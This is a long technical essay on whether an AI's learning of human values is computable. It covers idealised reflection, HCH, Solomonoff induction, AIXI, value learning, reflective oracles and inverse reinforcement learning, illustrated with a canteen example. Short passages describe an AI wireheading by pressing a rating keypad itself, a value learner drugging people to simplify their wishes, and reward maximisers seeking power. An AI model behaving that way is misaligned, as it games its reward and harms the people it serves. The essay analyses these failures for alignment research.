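Suppose the curry contains lamb. Maya ranks it above soup, but she also has moral principles, precise enough to write down as axioms, and would switch to soup if they implied that eating lamb is wrong. She checks all possible proofs in order of length. On day 412 she finds a proof that eating lamb is wrong, and moves soup to the top. She then worries that her principles contradict each other, in which case they would imply every statement. On day 9,630 she finds a contradiction, drops the proof and returns to curry for good.

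An observer on day 9,000 sees a ranking that has not changed for more than 23 years. The record would look the same if Maya's principles were consistent and her preference for soup were final. No method can find the final ranking for every set of principles. For any program, a logician can write consistent axioms that prove lamb is wrong if and only if the program halts, so a method that always found the final ranking would solve the halting problem.

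Two papers analysed procedures like Maya's. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considers a program that produces an endless sequence of guesses, and counts a problem as solved in the limit if, from some point on, all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, allows a procedure to change its answer any finite number of times and takes its last answer as correct. He proves that the yes-or-no questions such procedures can answer are exactly those in $\Delta_2$. So if Maya's view on each question changes only finitely often, and a program can simulate her reflection, her end point is limit computable.

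A machine with a halting oracle could find Maya's final view. It would query the oracle on whether her view ever changes after day 1, then after day 2, and so on, until the first "no", which identifies the final view. Without an oracle, no general procedure can certify that the last change has happened. If one could, a program could run the reflection until the procedure certified the last change and then output the current view, which would make every question in $\Delta_2$ computable.

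A bound on the number of changes does not always show whether the current view is final. Maya changes her mind at most twice, so an observer can be certain of her final view after day 9,630, but on day 9,000 the observer knows only that one more change is possible. Putnam shows that a question can be answered with a fixed bound on the changes exactly if it can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions to which a program can confirm a yes. For example, Maya's final choice is soup exactly if a proof against lamb exists *and* a contradiction does *not*. A bound on the number of days would be far more useful because it would make the end point computable.

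This limit applies to general methods, and particular cases may be easy. For example, someone might prove by other means that Maya's principles are consistent, and so show on day 412 that soup is final. The limit also depends on how reflection is idealised. A deterministic mind of fixed size in a closed environment has finitely many possible states, so its views eventually stop changing or repeat in a cycle. But Yudkowsky explicitly lets "thought faster" include more neurons and more computing power, and the views of a mind whose memory can grow without limit need not settle or cycle.

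### Reflection that does not settle

Utilities can converge even if they never stop changing. Suppose that on day *n* of her reflection Maya values soup at 2 and curry at $2 + (-1/2)^n$, which gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on. Her ranking reverses every day, but curry's value converges to 2, so in the limit she is indifferent. A machine that tracks only her ranking would wrongly report that her reflection has no result.

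If her values keep moving between, say, 1 and 3, her reflection has no end point. Yudkowsky anticipates this with his convergence condition, and where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wants the machine to keep options open and wait for people to decide. But whether a view ever settles, meaning that after some point it never changes again, is a $\Sigma_2$ question, so no program can even converge on the right answer in every case.

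Reflection may also lead the same person to different final preferences, depending on chance or on the order in which they meet the arguments. Yudkowsky expects that Fred, after years of education, would probably design different AIs in different possible futures. A machine could then try to estimate the probability that Maya ends up with each ranking. If her views settle with probability 1, these probabilities are limit computable, because the probability that she prefers soup on day *n* converges to the probability that she finally prefers it.

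Yudkowsky also wants volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Maya would have to reflect on how to reflect. If this gives her a single final rule, the problem gets no harder in principle, because a program can restart the main reflection whenever the rule changes, and after the last change it will use the right rule. The problem gets harder if every stage of the main reflection needs a new answer that is available only in the limit. *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (Schubert, 1974) studies nested limits of this sort. With two nested limits, a machine may need a halting oracle even to converge.

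### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Christiano proposed another way to define a person's considered judgement in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Suppose Maya has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". To plan the canteen's menu for a year, Maya might ask one copy about nutrition and another about cost, and each copy could divide her question further. Christiano considered HCH the best precise specification he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

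The definition may not determine an answer. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition. Christiano accepts that when chains of questions need not end, there is a whole class of solutions, and that ruling out the bad ones would take extra work. This matters for the halting problem. Suppose each copy receives the question "does this program halt from here?", runs the program for one step and passes on the new state. If the program halts, the last copy answers "yes" and the answer travels back up the tree. If it never halts, the definition is satisfied whether all the copies answer "yes" or all answer "no". When every chain ends, an ordinary program can compute the result by carrying out the recursion, so HCH offers no way round the limits of computability.

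It may still achieve a great deal within them. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, asks which problems such schemes could solve. In Hubinger's analysis, the human can carry out any algorithm that is fast in the sense used to define NP (a polynomial-time algorithm) but nothing harder, and can consult the AI model during training. The model can be arbitrarily powerful, and training makes it optimal. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers. Hubinger gave some of the schemes a higher class in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). In the updated list, each class contains the ones above it:

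| Class | Problems in it | Schemes that reach at least this class |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | An AI that imitates a person without help |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | Debate between two AIs before a human judge |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH, where copies exchange ordinary text |
| NEXP | A yes is checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
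| R | Decidable by some program | Strong HCH, where messages can also contain pointers to texts of any length |

The proof for weak HCH divides a long computation among the copies in the tree. For a Turing machine that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, one copy of Maya must work out which symbol is in a certain cell after a certain step. She asks other copies a few questions about the previous step, then applies the machine's table of instructions. Each copy's task is short even though the whole computation is immense, because each step number has at most 31 digits. In strong HCH, a copy can pass on a pointer to the machine's entire tape, so the tree can follow any computation that eventually halts.

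These results do not show that a real person with a real AI could do any of this. As one commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out, complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits. People can solve small instances of NP-hard problems, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Another commenter argued that if nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal models either, and safety arguments that assume optimal models do not apply to the ones people do build. Hubinger agreed that such arguments do not automatically apply, and replied that one would need guarantees that also hold for suboptimal models. The theorems are also about problems with a definite right answer, and using them here further assumes that Maya can divide a question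 about her values into small parts without losing what matters.

A commenter asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each copy had a day to think and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers. The commenter doubted this, because a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. If one copy in a million produced a persuasive mistake, the tree would contain about 1,100 such mistakes, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top.

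### Acting without the end point

A designer can avoid the computability limit by fixing the amount of reflection in advance, but the result may then depend on an arbitrary number. With a budget of 9,000 days, the machine serves Maya soup, and with 10,000 it serves her curry. A large budget also leaves the practical problem of predicting the result without running the whole deliberation. Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should stop when a volition is too chaotic is less arbitrary, and he intends failures to be visible and safe. The rule works when the machine can detect its own uncertainty. On day 9,000, however, Maya's view looks stable, so a machine that judged by stability would not stop.

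Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, instead lets the machine act while it is uncertain where a person's reflection would end. The machine rates each action by the judgement the person would reach about it after idealised reflection, and chooses the action with the highest expected rating. The usual approach would rate outcomes, and Christiano leaves open whether rating actions is a satisfactory substitute. Suppose Maya would rate serving soup at 2 either way, and serving the lamb curry at 3 if her reflection ends in its favour and −10 if it ends against it. The machine should serve soup if it thinks the probability that her reflection ends against the curry is above 1/13, or about 8%. It can make this choice today, and revise the probability as the search for a proof continues.

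But the probability depends on the machine's starting assumptions, and two machines with different assumptions may serve different lunches for decades without evidence refuting either. The method is also sensitive to extreme possibilities. If the bad verdict gave the curry a value of −10,000, a probability of one in ten thousand would be enough to rule it out, so the designer has to limit how much any possible end point can count.

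Others deny that the end point has any special authority. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value is circular, indeterminate and too passive. He doubts that reflection can supply a privileged standard without strong assumptions about how it turns out. He still thinks that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical advisers. Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is a standard defence of grounding reasons in what fully rational people would want. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects the book's account of what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

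If Carlsmith is right that the end point of reflection binds nobody, it matters much less that no program can certify it. A machine can still tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, and Maya that the curry contains peanuts. But it no longer has a single target for cases in which reflection would change what someone values. These cases were a large part of Yudkowsky's reason for extrapolating, since he feared locking in a present practice that later generations would condemn as we now condemn slavery. Without a single target, someone has to choose which processes of reflection count and how far to follow them, including for people who do not want their views to change.

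## Universal learners: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A machine can still learn from what Maya does now, even if it cannot certify where her reflection would end. Theorists study learners with no limit on computing to see how much of this learning is impossible in principle. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, a predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent called AIXI, which also chooses actions. Neither is computable, but whether this means that no machine can learn what people want depends on what these learners compute.

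### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose Maya orders either soup or curry every day, and a machine records 0 for soup and 1 for curry. To predict the next digit, Solomonoff's method considers all the programs that could have printed the record so far. It runs them on a universal machine *U*, which can execute any program but cannot erase anything it has printed. If someone chose the bits of the program by tossing a coin, the probability that *U* would print something beginning with the record *x* is

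$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that only add bits to one it already includes.) A 20-bit program contributes about one in a million and a 30-bit program about one in a billion, so short programs dominate. The predicted probability of curry is $M(x1)/M(x)$, the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

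After thirty days of soup, one program that fits the record prints 0 forever, and another prints thirty 0s and then only 1s. If the first is 15 bits long and the second is 25, the first has 1,024 times the weight. With only these two programs, the machine would give soup a 99.9% probability on day 31.

Some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing anything else. The probabilities of soup and curry therefore add up to less than 1, which makes *M* a "semimeasure", not an ordinary probability distribution. No program can filter out all the programs that stop printing, because that would require solving a version of the halting problem.

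*M* is lower semicomputable, because a machine can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program *p* finishes printing *x*. But *M* is not computable, as Leike and Hutter prove by diagonalization. If a program could compute *M*, Maya could run it every morning and order the dish with the lower predicted probability. *M* would never give her actual order a probability above one half, so after *t* days it would give her record a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But her ordering rule would itself be a program of fixed length, and *M* gives the output of any such program at least some fixed positive weight, however long the output becomes. Once *t* is large enough, $2^{-t}$ is smaller than that weight, which is a contradiction.

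### What it costs to learn a person

The same fixed weight explains why the method learns so well. Let μ be the true probabilities of Maya's orders given her past ones, and suppose a program can compute them. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. For yes-or-no observations, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right]\le K(\mu)\ln\sqrt{2}$$

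where $x_{<t}$ is the record before day *t*. The left side is the expected total of the squared errors over an endless series of predictions, and the right side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof uses the fact that *M* gives every record at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. *M* can therefore fall behind the true probabilities by at most *K*(μ) halvings in all, and every error uses up part of that allowance.

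If a million bits (125 kilobytes) are enough to describe how Maya chooses, the total squared error is at most about 350,000. Predicting 50% for an order that was certain adds 0.25 to the error, so the bound allows almost 1.4 million such predictions, or 38 years of them at a hundred choices a day. A full description of her brain might be far longer. At one bit for each of some 100 trillion connections, the bound rises to 35 trillion, and the theorem guarantees nothing within her lifetime. But a learner that has observed many other people has already learned most of what Maya has in common with them. The bound then depends roughly on the length of a description of how she differs.

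The method also compares well with a predictor that knows μ from the start. Leike and Hutter report that if that predictor makes *E* errors, Solomonoff's makes at most *E* plus a term that grows with the square root of *E*. But the theorem does not give a time after which large errors stop. Maya may follow a simple rule for ten years and then make an exception, and the learner cannot tell which exception is the last. Even a perfect forecast of her orders would not determine her preferences, since different preferences can lead to the same orders.

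### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that influences what it observes. In round *t* it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In the canteen, the action could be the dish it serves and the reward a rating that Maya enters on a keypad. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of any series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI mixes all environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with more weight for simpler ones:

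$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu)\propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The value of a policy π after a history *h* is the discounted reward that this mixture leads the agent to expect:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{t:k}} \gamma_k\, r_k\; \xi(e_{1:k}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the discount for round *k*, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from round *t* onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. AIXI takes an action with the highest value, assuming that it will also act optimally in every later round.

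No program can compute AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine is used to define it. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn that following its own policy brings no reward. Since it gives this environment some fixed weight, deviating would eventually look better, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

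Leike and Hutter locate these objects more precisely in the arithmetical hierarchy:

| Object | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| *M*(*x*) | Approach from below | Compute |
| The prediction *M*(1 given *x*) | Converge on it (limit computable) | Approach from below or from above |
| *M* without the programs that fall silent | Approach from above with a halting oracle | Converge on it without an oracle, for some universal machines |
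| Best policy in a known, computable environment | Converge on it | |
| Policy within ε of the best in such an environment | Compute | |
| Optimal AIXI | Converge on it with a halting oracle ($\Delta_3$) | Compute, and by default converge on it without an oracle |
| AIXI within ε of optimal | Converge on it ($\Delta_2$) | Compute, for some universal machines |

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable as originally defined. The first, which is avoidable, is that the original formula for value counted only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose serving curry gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while serving soup gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. Under the original formula, soup has the higher value. The formula above counts every reward received and is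 also easier to compute. The second reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value.

### Why ties matter

A program's estimates of two values can converge to a tie while their ranking keeps reversing, as Maya's valuations of soup and curry did during her reflection. A program that always picks the dish with the higher current estimate will then never settle on one. Breaking ties in favor of soup does not help, because the program would have to determine whether curry is truly better or the estimates are only fluctuating around a tie. In the arithmetical hierarchy, "curry is strictly better" is a $\Sigma_2$ question and "soup is at least as good" is a $\Pi_2$ question, so a policy that applies the tie-breaking rule correctly may need a halting oracle even to converge.

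Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen by constructing an environment with infinitely many possible worlds. Curry gives reward 1 forever in every world. Soup gives reward 1 forever in world number *i* only if the *i*th program on some list halts. The two dishes tie exactly when every program on the list halts, so a policy that always breaks ties in favour of soup decides a $\Pi_2$ question. This theorem concerns the best policy for a specially built environment. For AIXI's own mixture, they prove only the weaker lower bound that no version of AIXI is computable.

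This part of the limit matters little in practice, because it only affects which of two equally good dishes the machine serves. The machine can avoid it by keeping its current choice until another dish leads by more than some margin. Once the estimates have almost converged, small fluctuations no longer cause a switch, and the choice settles. If the margins shrink fast enough from round to round, the total loss stays below ε.

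Even near-optimal choices can be uncomputable, because two actions can differ greatly in value when no program can determine which is better. Leike and Hutter choose a universal machine that gives a large weight to the following environment. After a signal encoding a number *n*, one action gives reward 0.5 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if program *n* halts, and otherwise leads to the end of the environment. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. It is unknown whether the same bound holds for universal machines that are not chosen to favor such an environment.

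### AIXI is given its values

None of these theorems is about learning values. AIXI receives its reward as a number in its percepts, and someone has to decide beforehand what produces that number. AIXI is uncertain only about which actions will bring high rewards. If it learned that it could press the keypad in Maya's place, it could collect the top rating forever without feeding anyone, a failure known as wireheading. Even a computable version of AIXI would have this fault.

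Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a different kind of agent for this reason. His value learner does not know the utility function it should maximise, and treats its observations as evidence about it. It chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid \text{past}, a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where *h* runs over complete histories and *U* over possible utility functions. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.6 to Maya valuing soup at 1 and curry at 0, and 0.4 to the reverse. Serving soup at once has an expected utility of 0.6. If asking her first costs 0.1 and she answers truthfully, asking has an expected utility of 0.9, so the machine asks. Pressing the keypad itself is worth nothing, provided that $P(U\mid h)$ treats only Maya's own presses as evidence.

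If there are finitely many histories and utility functions, and the probabilities are computable, this formula is a finite sum. A program can evaluate it to any accuracy, although the sum may be impractically long. Learning values is therefore not inherently uncomputable. The uncomputability comes from the universal prior, which a designer uses to make the learner consider every computable environment.

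The difficult part of Dewey's proposal is $P(U\mid h)$, which he leaves to the designer. If the prior about what Maya will order next is wrong, her orders correct it. But no percept contains her utility function, so if the designer is wrong about what counts as evidence for it, more percepts need not correct the mistake. A universal prior does not specify how percepts relate to her utility function, because it measures only how simple a hypothesis is and how well it predicts.

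*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "observation-utility maximisers" for agents that evaluate expected outcomes with their current utility function, and finds that such agents avoid ordinary wireheading. But specifying the learning process remains hard. For example, if a drug made people want only the drug, a value learner might be motivated to give it to them because their wishes would then be easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more concrete scheme, in which the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about the true utility function and so does not pursue the signal for its own sake. This agent is as easy to control as one that maximises reward, and it avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a fixed utility function. Both approaches still depend on the designer's account of how the evidence relates to what people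 want.

### Replacing the reward with a utility function

A more modest change keeps AIXI's beliefs but lets the user specify the utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) does this for utility functions on whole histories. One motive is safety, since an agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

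They require the utility function to be continuous, as every computable one is, because otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $1-1/t$ if Maya opens it on day *t*, and nothing if she never does. Whichever day she picks, the next would be better. By waiting long enough, she can get as close as she likes to a value of 1, but no policy reaches it.

Their agent also needs a way to interpret hypotheses that may stop making predictions, whose probabilities for what comes next sum to less than one. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest that the missing probability may instead represent ignorance about what comes next. They then evaluate each policy by its worst case over all the ways of assigning that probability.

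The choice of reading can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 in every round, and a risky one pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The safe policy is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is read as death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it is read as missing information and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every missing round, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. A person's attitude to death or to missing information should determine which reading the machine uses. The data cannot determine this, because both readings fit the same percepts.

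The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, the worst-case value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate it with estimates that never decrease. Under the death reading with negative rewards, the value may not be lower semicomputable. This advantage does not directly make AIXI's choices easier to compute, since Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version needs only estimates that converge.

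### Utilities without an upper limit

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but many things people care about have no obvious maximum. For example, someone may think that each additional person who gets lunch matters as much as the one before. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that, in his setting, expected utilities under a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. A universal learner therefore cannot use an unbounded utility function like this one.

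To see why, suppose a machine's utility is the total number of lunches it observes people eating. For each program *n* that halts and prints a number, there is a hypothesis under which everything so far happens as it did, and from tomorrow people eat at least as many lunches as program *n* prints. The probability of each such hypothesis has a computable positive lower bound, which shrinks as *n* grows. The largest number printed by any of the first *n* programs infinitely often exceeds any computable function of *n*, including one divided by the lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each add at least one expected lunch, and the sum has no finite value.

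This is true of every policy, so the machine cannot rank policies by expected utility. More evidence does not help, because all these hypotheses fit the evidence already collected, and there are always new ones that fit the next observation. A halting oracle or a margin of error would not make an infinite sum finite either. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extends the result to agents that interact with their environment over many rounds. Even if utility lacks only an upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

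The paper lists several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is a bounded utility function, but it must eventually value additional lunches less and less, which the person may reject. A smaller set of hypotheses may also work, but it rules out some computable worlds in advance. The theorem also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc questions this assumption, since people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. Utilities that depend on something else may or may not have finite expectations. Finally, the utility function could be uncomputable. For example, if a history's utility is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but every policy has a finite expected utility, though this function would represent few people's preferences.

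### Approximations that never agree

An uncomputable ideal may still have useful approximations. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is uncomputable, but file compressors approximate it in a useful way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the pretraining of large language models as an approximation of universal compression under limited resources that improves with scale. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next, and a model that does this well can also encode the text in few bits. Other approximations, such as the speed prior that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, stay closer to the original theory. The speed prior penalises slow explanations as well as long ones, which makes a version of AIXI computable, though still impractical.

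But every computable approximation gives up some of the original guarantee. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the diagonal argument against a computable *M* applies to any computable predictor. Suppose machine A predicts Maya's orders, and she has a copy of A's program and always orders the dish that A gives the lower probability. Her behaviour is computable, but A will never predict her actual order with a probability above one half. Machine B, which has A's program among its hypotheses, can learn her rule and come to assign each order a probability close to one. A's and B's predictions then never converge, even though both machines receive the same evidence.

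Two common replies to objections against Solomonoff's method conflict, because the first relies on a property that approximations to *M* can lack. The first objection is that the weights depend on the universal machine. "Soup forever" may be the shortest program on one machine, while "thirty soups, then curry" is shorter on another. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so each version of *M* gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the weight that another version gives it, and their predictions almost surely converge. The second objection is that *M* is uncomputable, and defenders reply that one can use an approximation. But two computable priors may each rule out sequences that the other allows, and then at least one of them gives a positive probability to their predictions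 moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on more of the same data.

A defender could treat the uncomputable prior as the learner's real beliefs and the computed numbers as imperfect reports of them, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine, which acts on the numbers it computes. One could also allow only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible. These would converge, but they would all have to exclude some computable sequences, so the method would no longer be free of assumptions about the world. That is not a loss for people who already regard a prior as a statement of someone's assumptions.

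The second solution seems good enough for learning about people. A designer can assume that a person's choices come from some program that runs within a fixed, generous time limit. A mixture of all such programs is computable, although it takes longer to run than any of them. If the assumption is correct, two learners that give positive weight to every program in this class will both converge on the true probabilities, and therefore on each other's predictions. Maya cannot defeat such a learner by calculation, because working out its predictions takes longer than the time limit.

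A person can make the machine's predictions wrong if she sees them. If a screen in the canteen shows that she will probably order soup, she may order curry for that reason, and then no forecast on the screen will be reliable. The designer can have the machine treat what it displays as one of its actions and predict her response without showing her that second prediction. Although the machine's predictions converge in the long run, the early ones still depend on the prior.

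### Two learners that model each other

Machine A fails because Maya can compute its predictions but it cannot compute hers. When two equally capable learners try to predict each other, each faces the same problem. If each simulates the other, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation ever finishes. Unlimited computing power does not help AIXI here. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the environment.

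Game theorists know a general form of this as the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule in an endlessly repeated game learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof requires each player to give some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes are easy to find, such as the strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until a certain day, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. For richer classes, several theorems suggested that no solution existed.

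*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) found one using a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle to find out whether a given program, on a given input, prints a certain symbol with a probability greater than *p*. The program being queried about may also use the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, and may return a random answer if the two are equal. If the program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in some consistent way.

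Random answers let the oracle avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to order soup, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always order curry, and if it always answered no, the program would always order soup, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program orders soup with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A halting oracle can't use random answers this way because a program either halts or doesn't, so it can't determine whether programs that consult it halt.

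Some reflective oracles are limit computable, although the original existence proof gave no way to construct one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such oracles to define a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. They also fill a gap in the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium.

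In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Players who do not know the game can use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response then converges to 1. These strategies are limit computable.

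The oracle also resolves ties between actions. To choose between soup and curry, a player writes a program that prints "soup" with probability above one half if and only if soup has the higher value, then asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either dish is optimal. An exactly optimal strategy for environments in this class can therefore be limit computable, because it doesn't have to choose a particular action when there is a tie.

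All players must use the same oracle, and an approximation to it does not indicate when its answers have become reliable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes its result as purely theoretical but notes that computable approximations are possible. *From AGI to ASI* reports that Meulemans and colleagues further extended the work in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents in it.

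An equilibrium is not enough for a machine that is supposed to help Maya. Suppose the machine cooks curry or soup, Maya brings rice or bread, and both rank curry with rice first and soup with bread second. If the machine has learned that Maya brings bread, it should cook soup, and if she has learned that it cooks soup, she should bring bread. Each predicts the other perfectly and neither gains by changing alone, so they may keep having soup with bread even though both rank curry with rice higher.

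## Inferring the reward of an agent assumed to be rational

A value learner needs a rule that connects what Maya does with what she wants. The simplest rule is that she does whatever is best for her. Suppose an observer knows that she follows this rule, and knows her discount factor, how each lunch affects the next day, and her whole policy, including what she would order in situations that have never come up. This is more than any real observer knows, but it is still not enough to identify her reward function.

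### Why many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an optimal policy. Suppose each state has a reward, and *R* is the list of them. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when Maya follows her policy π, and $P_a$ the table when she takes action *a* in every state. Then π is optimal if and only if

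$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists Maya's expected total discounted reward from each state if she follows π. The factor in front is the difference between her next-state probabilities under π and under *a*, so the condition means that she never gains by departing from her policy for one step. Each row is a linear inequality in $R$, and infinitely many rewards usually satisfy them all.

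A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed policy. If Maya cares about nothing, soup every day is as good as any other policy. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward and gives a definite answer, but nothing in Maya's behaviour shows that her preferences are strong.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity remains whatever environment the observer puts the person in. It includes the zero reward, as well as the unit and zero point, which are as arbitrary for rewards as for utilities. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but to different behaviour in another. Apart from the zero reward,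 only experimental ambiguity could mislead a machine about what Maya would choose elsewhere. Designers usually dismiss the zero reward because they don't believe people are indifferent to everything.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change to the reward is potential shaping. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

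$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each day Maya gains the discounted potential of the state she enters and loses the potential of the state she leaves. She loses that gain the next day, so over an endless future everything cancels except −Φ of her starting state, which her choices cannot affect. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every decision process, and that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the process. They wanted to speed up learning programs by rewarding progress, and they traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that did not have this form.

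Maya's canteen has two states, an ordinary day and the day after a curry. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 on an ordinary day and −2 on the day after a curry.

| Day | Dish | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Soup | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Curry | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = 1.2 |
| After curry | Soup | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| After curry | Curry | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 |

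Under the original reward, curry spoils the next day, while under the shaped reward, Maya likes soup more than curry and enjoys soup just as much the day after a curry. Starting on an ordinary day, soup forever is worth 20 under both rewards. One curry followed by soup forever is worth 19.2 under both, which is 3 + 0 + 16.2 under the original reward and 1.2 + 1.8 + 16.2 under the shaped one. On the day after a curry, soup is worth 1.8 more than curry under both. We therefore can't tell which reward is hers from any record of her lunches in this canteen.

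### Perfect choices and noisy ones

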